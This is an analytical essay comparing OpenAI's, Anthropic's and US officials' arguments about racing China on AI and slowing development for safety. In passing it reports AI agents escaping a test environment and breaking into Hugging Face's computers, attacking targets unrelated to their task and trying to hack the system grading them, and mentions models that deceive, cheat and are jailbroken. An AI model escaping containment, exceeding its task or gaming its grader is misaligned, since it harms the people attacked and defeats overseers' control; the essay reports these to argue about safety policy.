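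AI could also be democratic in the values a model expresses. Altman wrote in the op-ed that leading in AI was partly about "exporting the values that the technology upholds". Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, and Lehane warned that the Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. American and Chinese products do differ in this way, but developers can change the values of a model that someone else trained. In February 2025 an American search company retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, and released the result. A dictatorship could likewise have an American model retrained if it had the weights or enough influence over the supplier.

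Altman most often uses "democratization" to mean wide access. In February 2026 he argued that concentrating advanced AI in one company or nation could create long-term risks for the world, according to Business Today (2026). Most large Chinese developers do well by this standard because they release their models' weights, which lets anyone with the hardware run or modify them. OpenAI released two models this way in 2025 but keeps its most powerful ones closed, as Wheatley (2026) notes in *Sam Altman voices fears*. OpenAI also provides wide access, with more than 1.2 billion weekly users, but it sets the terms and can change or withdraw the model. Open weights carry safety risks, since nobody can recall them after release and a skilled user can train away the safeguards.

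In 2023 Altman told a technology conference that people shouldn't trust him alone with AI and that all of humanity should eventually share control of it, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. He added that OpenAI's board could fire him. It did that November, but he was back in charge within days. The episode suggests that even the company's directors had limited power over him and that the public had none.

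In *Our principles* (2026), Altman wrote that "democratic processes" should settle the key decisions about AI, and that AI labs should not make them alone. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told the Council in September 2026 that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone if AI was to be democratic. On both occasions, he did not name a process that could overrule OpenAI. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of claiming to respect democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent.

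Torres's complaint is hard to answer as long as OpenAI decides what to train. The company could reply that it operates under the laws of an elected government, as other American companies do, and that Congress can pass stricter ones. That reply was weaker in 2025, when OpenAI asked to be exempt from laws that elected state legislators might pass.

Public control is the meaning of "democratic AI" that matters most for the risk of catastrophe. An effective public veto might keep a misaligned system under control, because it would give somebody outside the company the power to stop the system. Using an American data centre would not keep it under control, and neither would having many users.

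### A second danger returns in 2026

Altman was still making the case for democratic AI in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, traced his argument back to the op-ed and found that it still presented the same stark choice between democracies and authoritarian governments. But that month an OpenAI system escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an interview for Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman called this OpenAI's biggest wake-up call.

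By September Altman was talking about loss of control almost as much as he had in 2015. He said that AI companies needed to put "egos and competition aside" to deal with safety, and hinted at a pact between them (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). A day or so later he wrote that OpenAI would welcome a slower pace, so that capabilities didn't "get ahead of alignment and monitoring". He also wanted a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but he didn't think companies needed to wait for a new law or an exemption from the antitrust rules that limit cooperation between competitors.

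Vice President JD Vance found it strange that so many AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and told reporters that it felt like "a Trojan horse", according to ABC News. Critics in 2024 had thought Altman was talking up China to win subsidies, whereas Vance in 2026 thought he might be talking up danger to win regulation that suited him. OpenAI could gain from either, but the second suspicion is less plausible if the rules slow down the leading companies, because OpenAI is one of them.

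Altman still wanted America to be ahead. In the Fortune interview he argued that the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules while they compete for technological leadership. A week later OpenAI asked the United States to lead international work on standards for frontier AI, with a focus on recursive self-improvement. The standards would cover how to measure automated AI research, when a person must review it, and how to report incidents. OpenAI specified that they would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each country would decide whether to put them into law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*.

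In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI asked for standards on a process it was also trying to bring about. It listed "building an automated AI researcher" first among its goals and planned to use that system to work on alignment. It added that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it was safe.

At the Security Council two days later, Altman warned that AI might take control of the future away from people or put too much power in too few hands. He said that no person, company or country should be able to use the strongest models to force a worldview on the rest of the world. He added that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that competition was no excuse for rash decisions. Stanciuc notes that the meeting was the Council's first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI.

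In 2024 Altman's concern was that the wrong country would dominate. If no country should impose its worldview, that also limits what America may do if it wins. Altman went further in an interview with Politico, which Huxiu published in condensed form in October. He said AI could go wrong in two ways. People could lose control of it, or governments could restrict it so tightly in the name of safety that only a few companies or a single superpower had it. He thought the second outcome would be just as disastrous.

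Altman said he wanted America to have the strongest models, the most compute and the soundest rules, but he didn't want only Americans to benefit. He was sceptical of chip export controls. He thought they reflected a Cold War mindset that treats chips like uranium centrifuges, even though a company can train a model in one country and send the weights to another over a fibre-optic cable.

His point about weights is true but doesn't show that controlling chips is useless. A country still needs a great many chips to train a frontier model, and more to run one for millions of people. If anything, the ease of copying weights supports the security measures in the first proposal of his op-ed. The emphasis in the interview had also changed since March 2025, when Lehane wanted to keep strict controls on China and suggested extending them to chips for running models. The two positions are the same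 on friendly countries, since Lehane had wanted to remove the caps on how much compute they could buy.

Altman favoured limits and tests for frontier models, but he opposed licensing models one or two generations behind, even if some harm resulted. He thought society should tolerate limited harms that it understands in exchange for the benefits and for people's freedom, but should never risk a catastrophe. OpenAI had made a similar distinction in *AI progress and recommendations*, which argued that AI at around today's level should face few new rules and no "50-state patchwork", and treated superintelligence as a separate case.

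This distinction makes Altman's record look more consistent. In 2023 he asked for licences only for the most powerful systems, and in 2026 he again wanted to constrain only the most powerful. But the distinction doesn't explain the March 2025 request. SB 1047 targeted the most expensive frontier models, yet Lehane used it as his example of the kind of rule OpenAI wanted to escape.

### The November statement

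On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold.

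A limit of this kind needs a measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then over *N* pieces

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, the same as if it guessed among ten equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Constantin reports that OpenAI calls this measure its "closest approximation of model IQ", and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea the week before and published the company's scores.

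Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and falls fairly smoothly as models improve, so it is a convenient measure. But labs would have to test their models on the same text and make sure it wasn't in any model's training data. A model can also become more capable after its initial training, through practice on tasks or more time to think, without getting better at predicting text. And the score doesn't directly compare a system with people, who were already worse than language models at predicting the next word several years ago. OpenAI addresses part of this by basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Labs would then use perplexity to track the models' progress and tests of monitoring to decide where to stop.

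Altman and Brockman did not propose a level for the first limit, name anyone to check that labs were complying, or say what would happen to a lab that refused. A ceiling that applies to every lab in the world means preventing superintelligence above a certain level, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had argued in 2023 that prevention would need something close to global surveillance. The task may be easier if only a handful of companies have enough compute to get near the ceiling, but somebody would still have to inspect them. The proposal also brings back much of what a licence does, since a lab would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards before moving on, but it includes no authority that could refuse permission.

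The statement still presents AI as a contest between nations. OpenAI describes three "overlapping lenses" for looking at AI: commercial, national and human. It says the national lens is about countries' growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Altman and Brockman also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They argued for shared rules partly so that cautious labs wouldn't fall behind careless ones.

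Even so, the statement contradicts the claim that there is no third option. Altman now accepts that a democracy could win the race and still lose control of what it built, and he would rather have no superintelligence at all than that result. He still has the same preference about who should lead, but no longer thinks an American victory is enough to make the future safe.

Altman hasn't said which concern takes priority when the two conflict. Suppose OpenAI reaches the first limit and can't show that it has adequate safeguards, while a Chinese lab that never accepted the limit continues. The 2024 reasoning implies that OpenAI should continue too, since stopping would let the authoritarian side win, but under the November commitment it should stop. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again, which suggests it would stop, at least for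 a while.

How long the leading lab could wait without losing its lead depends on how far behind the Chinese lab is. Altman left this part of Aschenbrenner's argument out of the op-ed, but he discussed the gap in the Politico interview. He was confident that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than anything a Chinese company had, but said it was hard to say how many months ahead it was.

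## Amodei's case: keep democracies ahead, then use the lead to slow down

Dario Amodei thinks AI companies in democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over Chinese companies, but no more. He was vice president of research at OpenAI until he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. He has since given some of the industry's gravest warnings about AI while taking its hardest line on China. He sees no conflict between the two, because he thinks democracies can be careful only if China can't overtake them while they do so.

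### The entente

Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and science. He was less hopeful about politics and saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it can improve propaganda and surveillance as easily as it improves drugs. So he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and would offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to give up competing.

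Aschenbrenner proposes a similar deal with China, but he would offer it once China knew it had lost the race, while Amodei's coalition would add countries one at a time. The entente was also a plan for protecting democracy, and in 2024 Amodei did not present the lead as time for alignment research.

By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had specified the terms of membership. Members would share chips freely, defend one another and adopt compatible safety rules. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and have safeguards against it. For the United States, he suggested banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and making military ones accountable to courts and legislatures. A country that was not a natural ally could join if it met the standards. These terms are more specific than OpenAI's tiers, and they also bind the leading country, because Amodei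 doubts that AI can safely be entrusted entirely to either governments or companies.

The Decoder, an AI news site, called the plan "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War and quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". The Cold War comparison fits the chip embargo well, because Western countries similarly kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, but it fits the rest of the plan less well, since Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually.

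### Export controls as a safety measure

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and many people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei had just argued for stronger controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal piece he wrote with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most scientific fields by 2027.

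Amodei answered the sceptics in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling steadily for years, and DeepSeek's results roughly fit that trend. He argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on better models. He expected AI that was smarter than almost everyone at almost everything to require millions of chips. If China could get that many, both it and America would have such systems. Otherwise, only America and its allies would, at least for a while. The podcast ChinaTalk quoted his conclusion that DeepSeek's releases had made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

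This was still an argument about power. Amodei connected it to safety most clearly a year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that Amodei warned there of an existential risk from AI but thought it fundamentally impossible to stop or slow the technology, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. He allowed one partial exception. By denying autocracies the chips they needed, democracies would gain a buffer of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully. Laws and common standards could then restrain the race among their own companies.

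The arithmetic for Aschenbrenner's pause assumed that the rival carries on as before. Amodei wants to change that assumption. Let *G* be America's lead, counted in months of progress at full American speed, and let *u* and *c* be the speeds of America and China as fractions of that full speed. After *t* months the lead is

*G* + (*u* − *c*)*t*.

Suppose America is six months ahead and halves its speed to leave time for testing. If China continues at full speed, it catches up in a year. If a chip shortage also holds China to half speed, America can continue at the slower pace indefinitely and keep the same lead. Export controls are therefore a safety measure in Amodei's argument because they lower China's speed, *c*, which lets democracies lower their own, *u*.

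His emphasis on compute also explains why Amodei draws a different lesson from Chinese competition than OpenAI did when it asked for relief from state AI laws in 2025. He publicly opposed that year's attempt to block such laws without passing a federal one. If compute decides who leads, a testing requirement does little to reduce America's lead, while selling chips to China reduces it a great deal. This argument fails if chip export controls don't work, and whether they do is disputed.

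### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of China's. It said Chinese labs stayed that close through two workarounds. They smuggled American chips or rented time on them in foreign data centres. They also used distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, and they collected those outputs through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic thought America might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it cut off both the access to chips and the distillation.

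In the first scenario, America does so. By 2028 every leading lab is American, and the lead is still growing. When one of these labs makes a leap in capability, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic's example of such a leap is its own Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026 that can find software vulnerabilities by itself and combine them into attacks. Security teams in democracies use the delay to repair their systems. American AI supports most of the world economy, Chinese AI companies sell mainly to a few autocracies, and Washington has more leverage to bring Beijing into agreements on AI.

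In the second scenario, America leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls, and China can gain the advantage without ever having the best model. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Its military hackers get further into critical infrastructure in America and elsewhere. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, running models that are slightly worse than American ones but much cheaper.

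Anthropic gives two safety reasons for preferring the first scenario. If the two countries are close, companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also says Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When US government testers tried a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence that the Chinese models were easier to misuse, but much weaker evidence that a Chinese lab would be more likely to lose control of a superintelligence, because a model that refuses malicious requests isn't necessarily aligned.

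The paper leaves out the last step of the argument, in which the leader uses its lead to slow down. Anthropic says a lead would give democracies time to set rules for AI, but nobody in the paper's first scenario slows down. American labs keep releasing much stronger models, and their lead keeps growing. If they were using much of it for caution, it would probably level off or shrink. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because the contest has no finish line. That may well be true, but it makes the last step harder, because the leader never reaches a point where it has won and can safely slow down.

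### The September essay

On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked for the slowdown he had called impossible in January. He had changed his mind because of the speed-up he attributed to recursive self-improvement and the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

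He still thought that people who wanted a pause in 2023 had been wrong, because researchers couldn't have done much with the time. Studying alignment on the models of the time was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Models in 2026 could deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could study those behaviors directly. He believed that an extra year or two before AI became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time for alignment.

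His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Every frontier AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check that the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. AI companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help because of antitrust law.
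3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify what the other side is doing.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Reece (2026) reports in *Pacing the frontier* that Altman replied the same day, saying that OpenAI would take the step too and that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Puel observes that no AI lab had previously committed to such measures without waiting for others, though he considers the measures modest.

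Amodei says democracies may slow down only by the amount of their lead, which limits the second step and is hard to reconcile with his hope for an extra year or two. In May, Anthropic put the lead at several months or more. On that estimate, America can't delay as long as he wants unless export controls lengthen the lead first or China also agrees to slow down. This makes the third step close to a requirement unless the controls succeed quickly.

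### Five principles for a law

He turned the plan into an outline for legislation in the second pacing essay, on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
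3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The speed limit is the most original of these. Amodei suggests a waiting period rather than a ban on all self-improvement, which would outlaw a lot of harmless work, such as the code for filtering data that AI companies have used AI to write for years. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend that. People would then have time to examine each generation before it helped to build the next. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had adopted a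 14-day version as an experiment and delayed its next training run. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He wants a law because, with gaps that small, one company can't wait long unless its competitors wait too.

Amodei would let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. On China, he would combine domestic regulation with tighter chip controls, a ban on Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, action against distillation and better security for model weights. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies three bills Amodei supports for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

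Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

Competition with authoritarian states such as China is a reason for democracies not to pause for long on their own, but it doesn't rule out a short pause. By Amodei's own rule, a country that is six months ahead could halt completely for three months and still be ahead. To reject a short pause, he has to rely on his other reasons or on the practical difficulty of getting every company to stop and then start again.

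### Too slow for some critics and too fast for others

The essay annoyed people who want to win the AI race. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of doing either.

The charge about superintelligence doesn't account for Amodei's limit on how far democracies may slow down. Leavy would need to show that the lead is shorter than Amodei thinks, or that a regulator would misjudge it and slow the companies too much, which is a reasonable worry. But Anthropic's account of distillation offers some reassurance. If Chinese labs keep up partly by copying American models, which can bring them almost level but is a poor way to overtake, then China would slow down when America did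 (in the notation above, *c* would fall when *u* did).

Leavy's argument about open weights is stronger. Amodei wants someone to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once its weights are public. Yet people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months. Anthropic itself lists worldwide distribution as one area where America could lose despite having the best models. It proposes exporting American AI that stays under its makers' control, but that may be hard to sell to a country that can get a good Chinese model for free.

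Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period starting in January 2027 would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that America could impose the speed limit without using up its lead, and that doing so would gain little time.

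Lifland believes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would have America pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would want America to resume as slowly as it could without losing.

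His fallback is close to Amodei's main plan. They disagree about what to try first, and the right choice depends on how much work alignment still needs. A lead of 12 to 24 months is worth fighting for if Amodei is right that a year or two would make a great difference, but no lead proposed so far would be long enough if the work takes ten years. Neither of them can show how long it will take.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to the theory behind Anthropic, which Amodei calls the Race to the Top. In this theory, a company that develops good safety practices attracts talented people, and its competitors copy the practices to win them back. Amodei says this works best if the careful company is in front, but he admits that being in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws other companies into two races, one towards better safety and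 one towards superintelligence. He thinks this would be worthwhile if the safety practices were sufficient, but he considers them woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can set an example from second place, which would make the Race to the Top a weak reason for Anthropic to build the most powerful models.

### How a better model becomes domination

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a Chinese lead would let China dominate the democracies. He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, better cyberdefences or more factories. Amodei gives AI-driven drones as an example of the danger, but Bauschard points out that drones also require minerals, energy, factories and trained crews.

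Amodei had given a fuller answer in June. He imagined a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with ten million working on military strategy, ten million on manufacturing drones, ten million on weapons research, and so on. He suggested that a country without such a system, or even one three years behind, might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. This explains how intelligence could turn into military power, though somebody would still have to build the factories. But the comparison is based on a three-year gap, so it supports much weaker conclusions about a gap of several months, unless recursive self-improvement makes each month matter far more than it does now.

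Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control, yet treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. This isn't quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects would either run into alignment failures or avoid them and be able to dominate democracies militarily. Both outcomes would be bad, so he doesn't need to know which one would happen.

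But the same two possibilities exist for America, and Amodei passes over the first by saying that American companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks. The same essay describes an American company losing control of a swarm of agents, and smaller failures at Anthropic. If those incidents are as serious as he thinks, there is less reason to assume that an American lead would leave Americans in charge. Bauschard adds that a growing American lead might prompt China to act before it was too late, perhaps against Taiwan.

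### Who sets the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a scholar of media and politics, objects to letting the head of an AI company decide how the industry should slow down. He believes Amodei means what he writes, but argues that Amodei's proposals all help Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise them when they stop helping. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone taking the company public.

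Karpf is most convincing about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires those supervisors, and the government can fine a bank that ignores them. Evaluators invited by a company have no such power. Money makes this worse. Karpf says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff beside them will probably want to join them, and evaluators whom the industry pays equally well will depend on it. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

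He overstates his case when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block dangerous models, following the example of aviation safety. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company that defects can endanger everybody. He also wanted the law to require every company to let evaluators in. This answers the objection that companies could throw them out, but it doesn't settle who pays the evaluators or whether they can later take jobs at the companies they evaluate.

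The suspicion that Amodei is serving Anthropic's interests is harder to remove. Export controls and action against distillation hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a rule that copies Anthropic's existing practices burdens its American competitors more than it burdens Anthropic. But Anthropic turned away customers when it barred majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, a policy Chhabra described to the Senate. A speed limit would also burden the leading company at least as much as the others. Amodei's proposals could be good for both Anthropic and the public, but he can't settle that by vouching for his own motives. Congress and a president who had dismissed the danger would have to make the decision.

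## How winning became US policy, with and without the fear of catastrophe

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a lead in the AI race because it would give people time to be careful. The US officials who made winning the race government policy in 2024 and 2025 mostly argued instead that the leading country would be richer, stronger and able to set the world's standards. By the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, Donald Trump was talking about the danger of AI too, but his account of it changed from week to week.

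### The commission's Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) brought the idea of a national sprint to AGI into official policy advice on 19 November 2024. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security. All 12 commissioners approved the report, and the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

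The commission specified two measures, neither of which concerns safety. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defense secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

According to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), the commission was repeating Aschenbrenner's call for a "sprint to superintelligence", but it took up only part of his plan. He wanted the labs under one chain of command partly so that they could stop racing each other and slow down at the dangerous moment. Contracts with several companies would speed them all up without ending the competition between them.

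In February, Axios (2025) asked two of the commissioners whether people could lose control of AGI. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the programme to his colleagues, replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that the country would have to confront them. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was not worried "at this point" about the retreat from regulation. He would be more concerned if America were "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

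Axios had asked about AI that nobody controls, and Kuiken said which government he would rather have in control. His preference is a reason to fear a Chinese victory, but it doesn't make an American system safer.

The journalist Garrison Lovely read the report the day it came out and published his objections in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely looked for evidence for this in the report's 793 pages, which have 344 endnotes, and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that America race to build it.

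The report does discuss China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but Lovely points out that this differs from building AGI. The goal comes from a 2017 government plan that set a target of one trillion yuan for the size of China's AI industry, about $190 billion by his conversion. A commercial forecast he cites put the 2030 market at $155 billion in China and $224 billion in the United States. He concludes that the plan describes ordinary industrial growth. A country that expected AGI would presumably aim for far more.

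Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commission refers several times to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI as a model. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second description is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, so it isn't clear when the programme would have reached its goal.

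The mistakes are embarrassing, but they matter less than the missing evidence. The 2017 target is also weak evidence for Lovely's side, since it predates ChatGPT by five years and China's leaders could have changed their minds. He says he isn't claiming that China is *not* racing.

The commissioners received classified briefings and can put findings in a classified annex, so they may have known more than they published, but Kuiken's explanation doesn't suggest that they did. He told Axios that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time and shouldn't rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. In May 2025 he said of China's AI developers, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," and added that Americans should assume so "at all times" (The Washington Times, 2025).

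This may be a sensible precaution for a military planner, who would rather overestimate a rival than underestimate one, but it is a poor basis for a claim about what the rival is doing, because no evidence could count against it. Lovely compares it to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American hawks warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

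Replying to Lovely, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked supporters of the race what America would do if it got AGI a year before China. It could hack or bomb Chinese AI projects, sell China access, or just enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until China caught up. Gwern thinks the leaders of the original Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects. Aschenbrenner would spend some of the year on alignment and then offer China a deal. In its recommendation, the commission does not say what America should do after "acquiring" AGI.

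### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration made winning the AI race its official policy on 23 July 2025, with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the president's advisers on science, AI and national security, signed the introduction. They describe "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compare it to the space race. They write that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

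That goal differs from Aschenbrenner's, which is to build superintelligence first. A country could have the most AI companies, data centres and foreign customers without being the first to build superintelligence, or the reverse. The introduction lists new medicines, new industries, better jobs and national security as reasons for winning, but not time for safety research.

Deregulation is the plan's first policy. The private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", and AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan praises Trump for rescinding President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. It also contains these instructions:

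- Federal agencies should identify and then revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI.
- Agencies that fund AI should consider a state's regulatory climate, and limit the money if its rules could make the funding less effective.
- The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, should review the investigations it began under Biden, so that they don't "unduly burden AI innovation".

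The plan says Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that don't unduly restrict innovation. It doesn't say whether a law like SB 1047, California's vetoed bill on catastrophic harm, would count as prudent.

The plan treats risk more seriously than its slogans suggest. The introduction calls for "constant vigilance" against theft, misuse and "emerging and unforeseen risks". The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), controlling AI systems, and making them harder to trick. It also covers preparation for AI incidents, federal testing of frontier models for national security risks, and biosecurity.

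People worried about loss of control have asked for much of this research. The plan instead calls for it because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The same research may well make AI safer whatever the motive. But a government that wants control research so that it can use AI in more places has no reason to wait for the results before building more powerful systems.

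Much of the plan would also please Aschenbrenner, including its calls for faster construction of power plants, data centres secure enough to resist the most capable foreign governments, help for AI companies against spies, and stricter enforcement of chip export controls. The clearest difference is over open-weight models. Aschenbrenner wants the weights of the best models kept secret, while the plan encourages developers to publish theirs because American open models could become the global standard, though it leaves the decision to each company. Publishing makes sense if victory is measured by the size of an ecosystem, but anyone who treats the lead as a safety margin should be uneasy about it, since China can download a published model as easily as anyone else.

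In June 2026 Trump moved away from pure deregulation by signing an order that gives the government access to the most advanced models 30 days before their public release. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, an earlier draft had required 90 days, and Trump had shelved the order less than two weeks before he signed it. Aides persuaded him that the administration couldn't put off a framework for AI indefinitely. Thirty days is short compared with the three-month delay in Aschenbrenner's example, and a company may already have been using the model internally by the time the government reviews it.

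### Fear and deregulation together

The officials who shaped this policy did not all agree about the danger. Fortune (2025) described Sacks, Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as advocates of rapid deployment and minimal regulation. This outlook draws on accelerationism, the belief that faster technological progress is good in itself and that too much caution does more harm than good. *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) quotes a 2023 manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." On that view, a safety rule also causes deaths, because it delays cures.

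Someone can also fear AI and oppose rules for it. Altman is the best-documented example among the executives, given his 2015 warning and OpenAI's 2025 request for relief from state laws. JD Vance has expressed both views more mildly. He told a Paris summit in February 2025 that onerous regulation would paralyse "one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", and told reporters in September 2026 that the administration was "concerned" about AI. Elon Musk joined Altman and Amodei that month in saying that development needed to slow down (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

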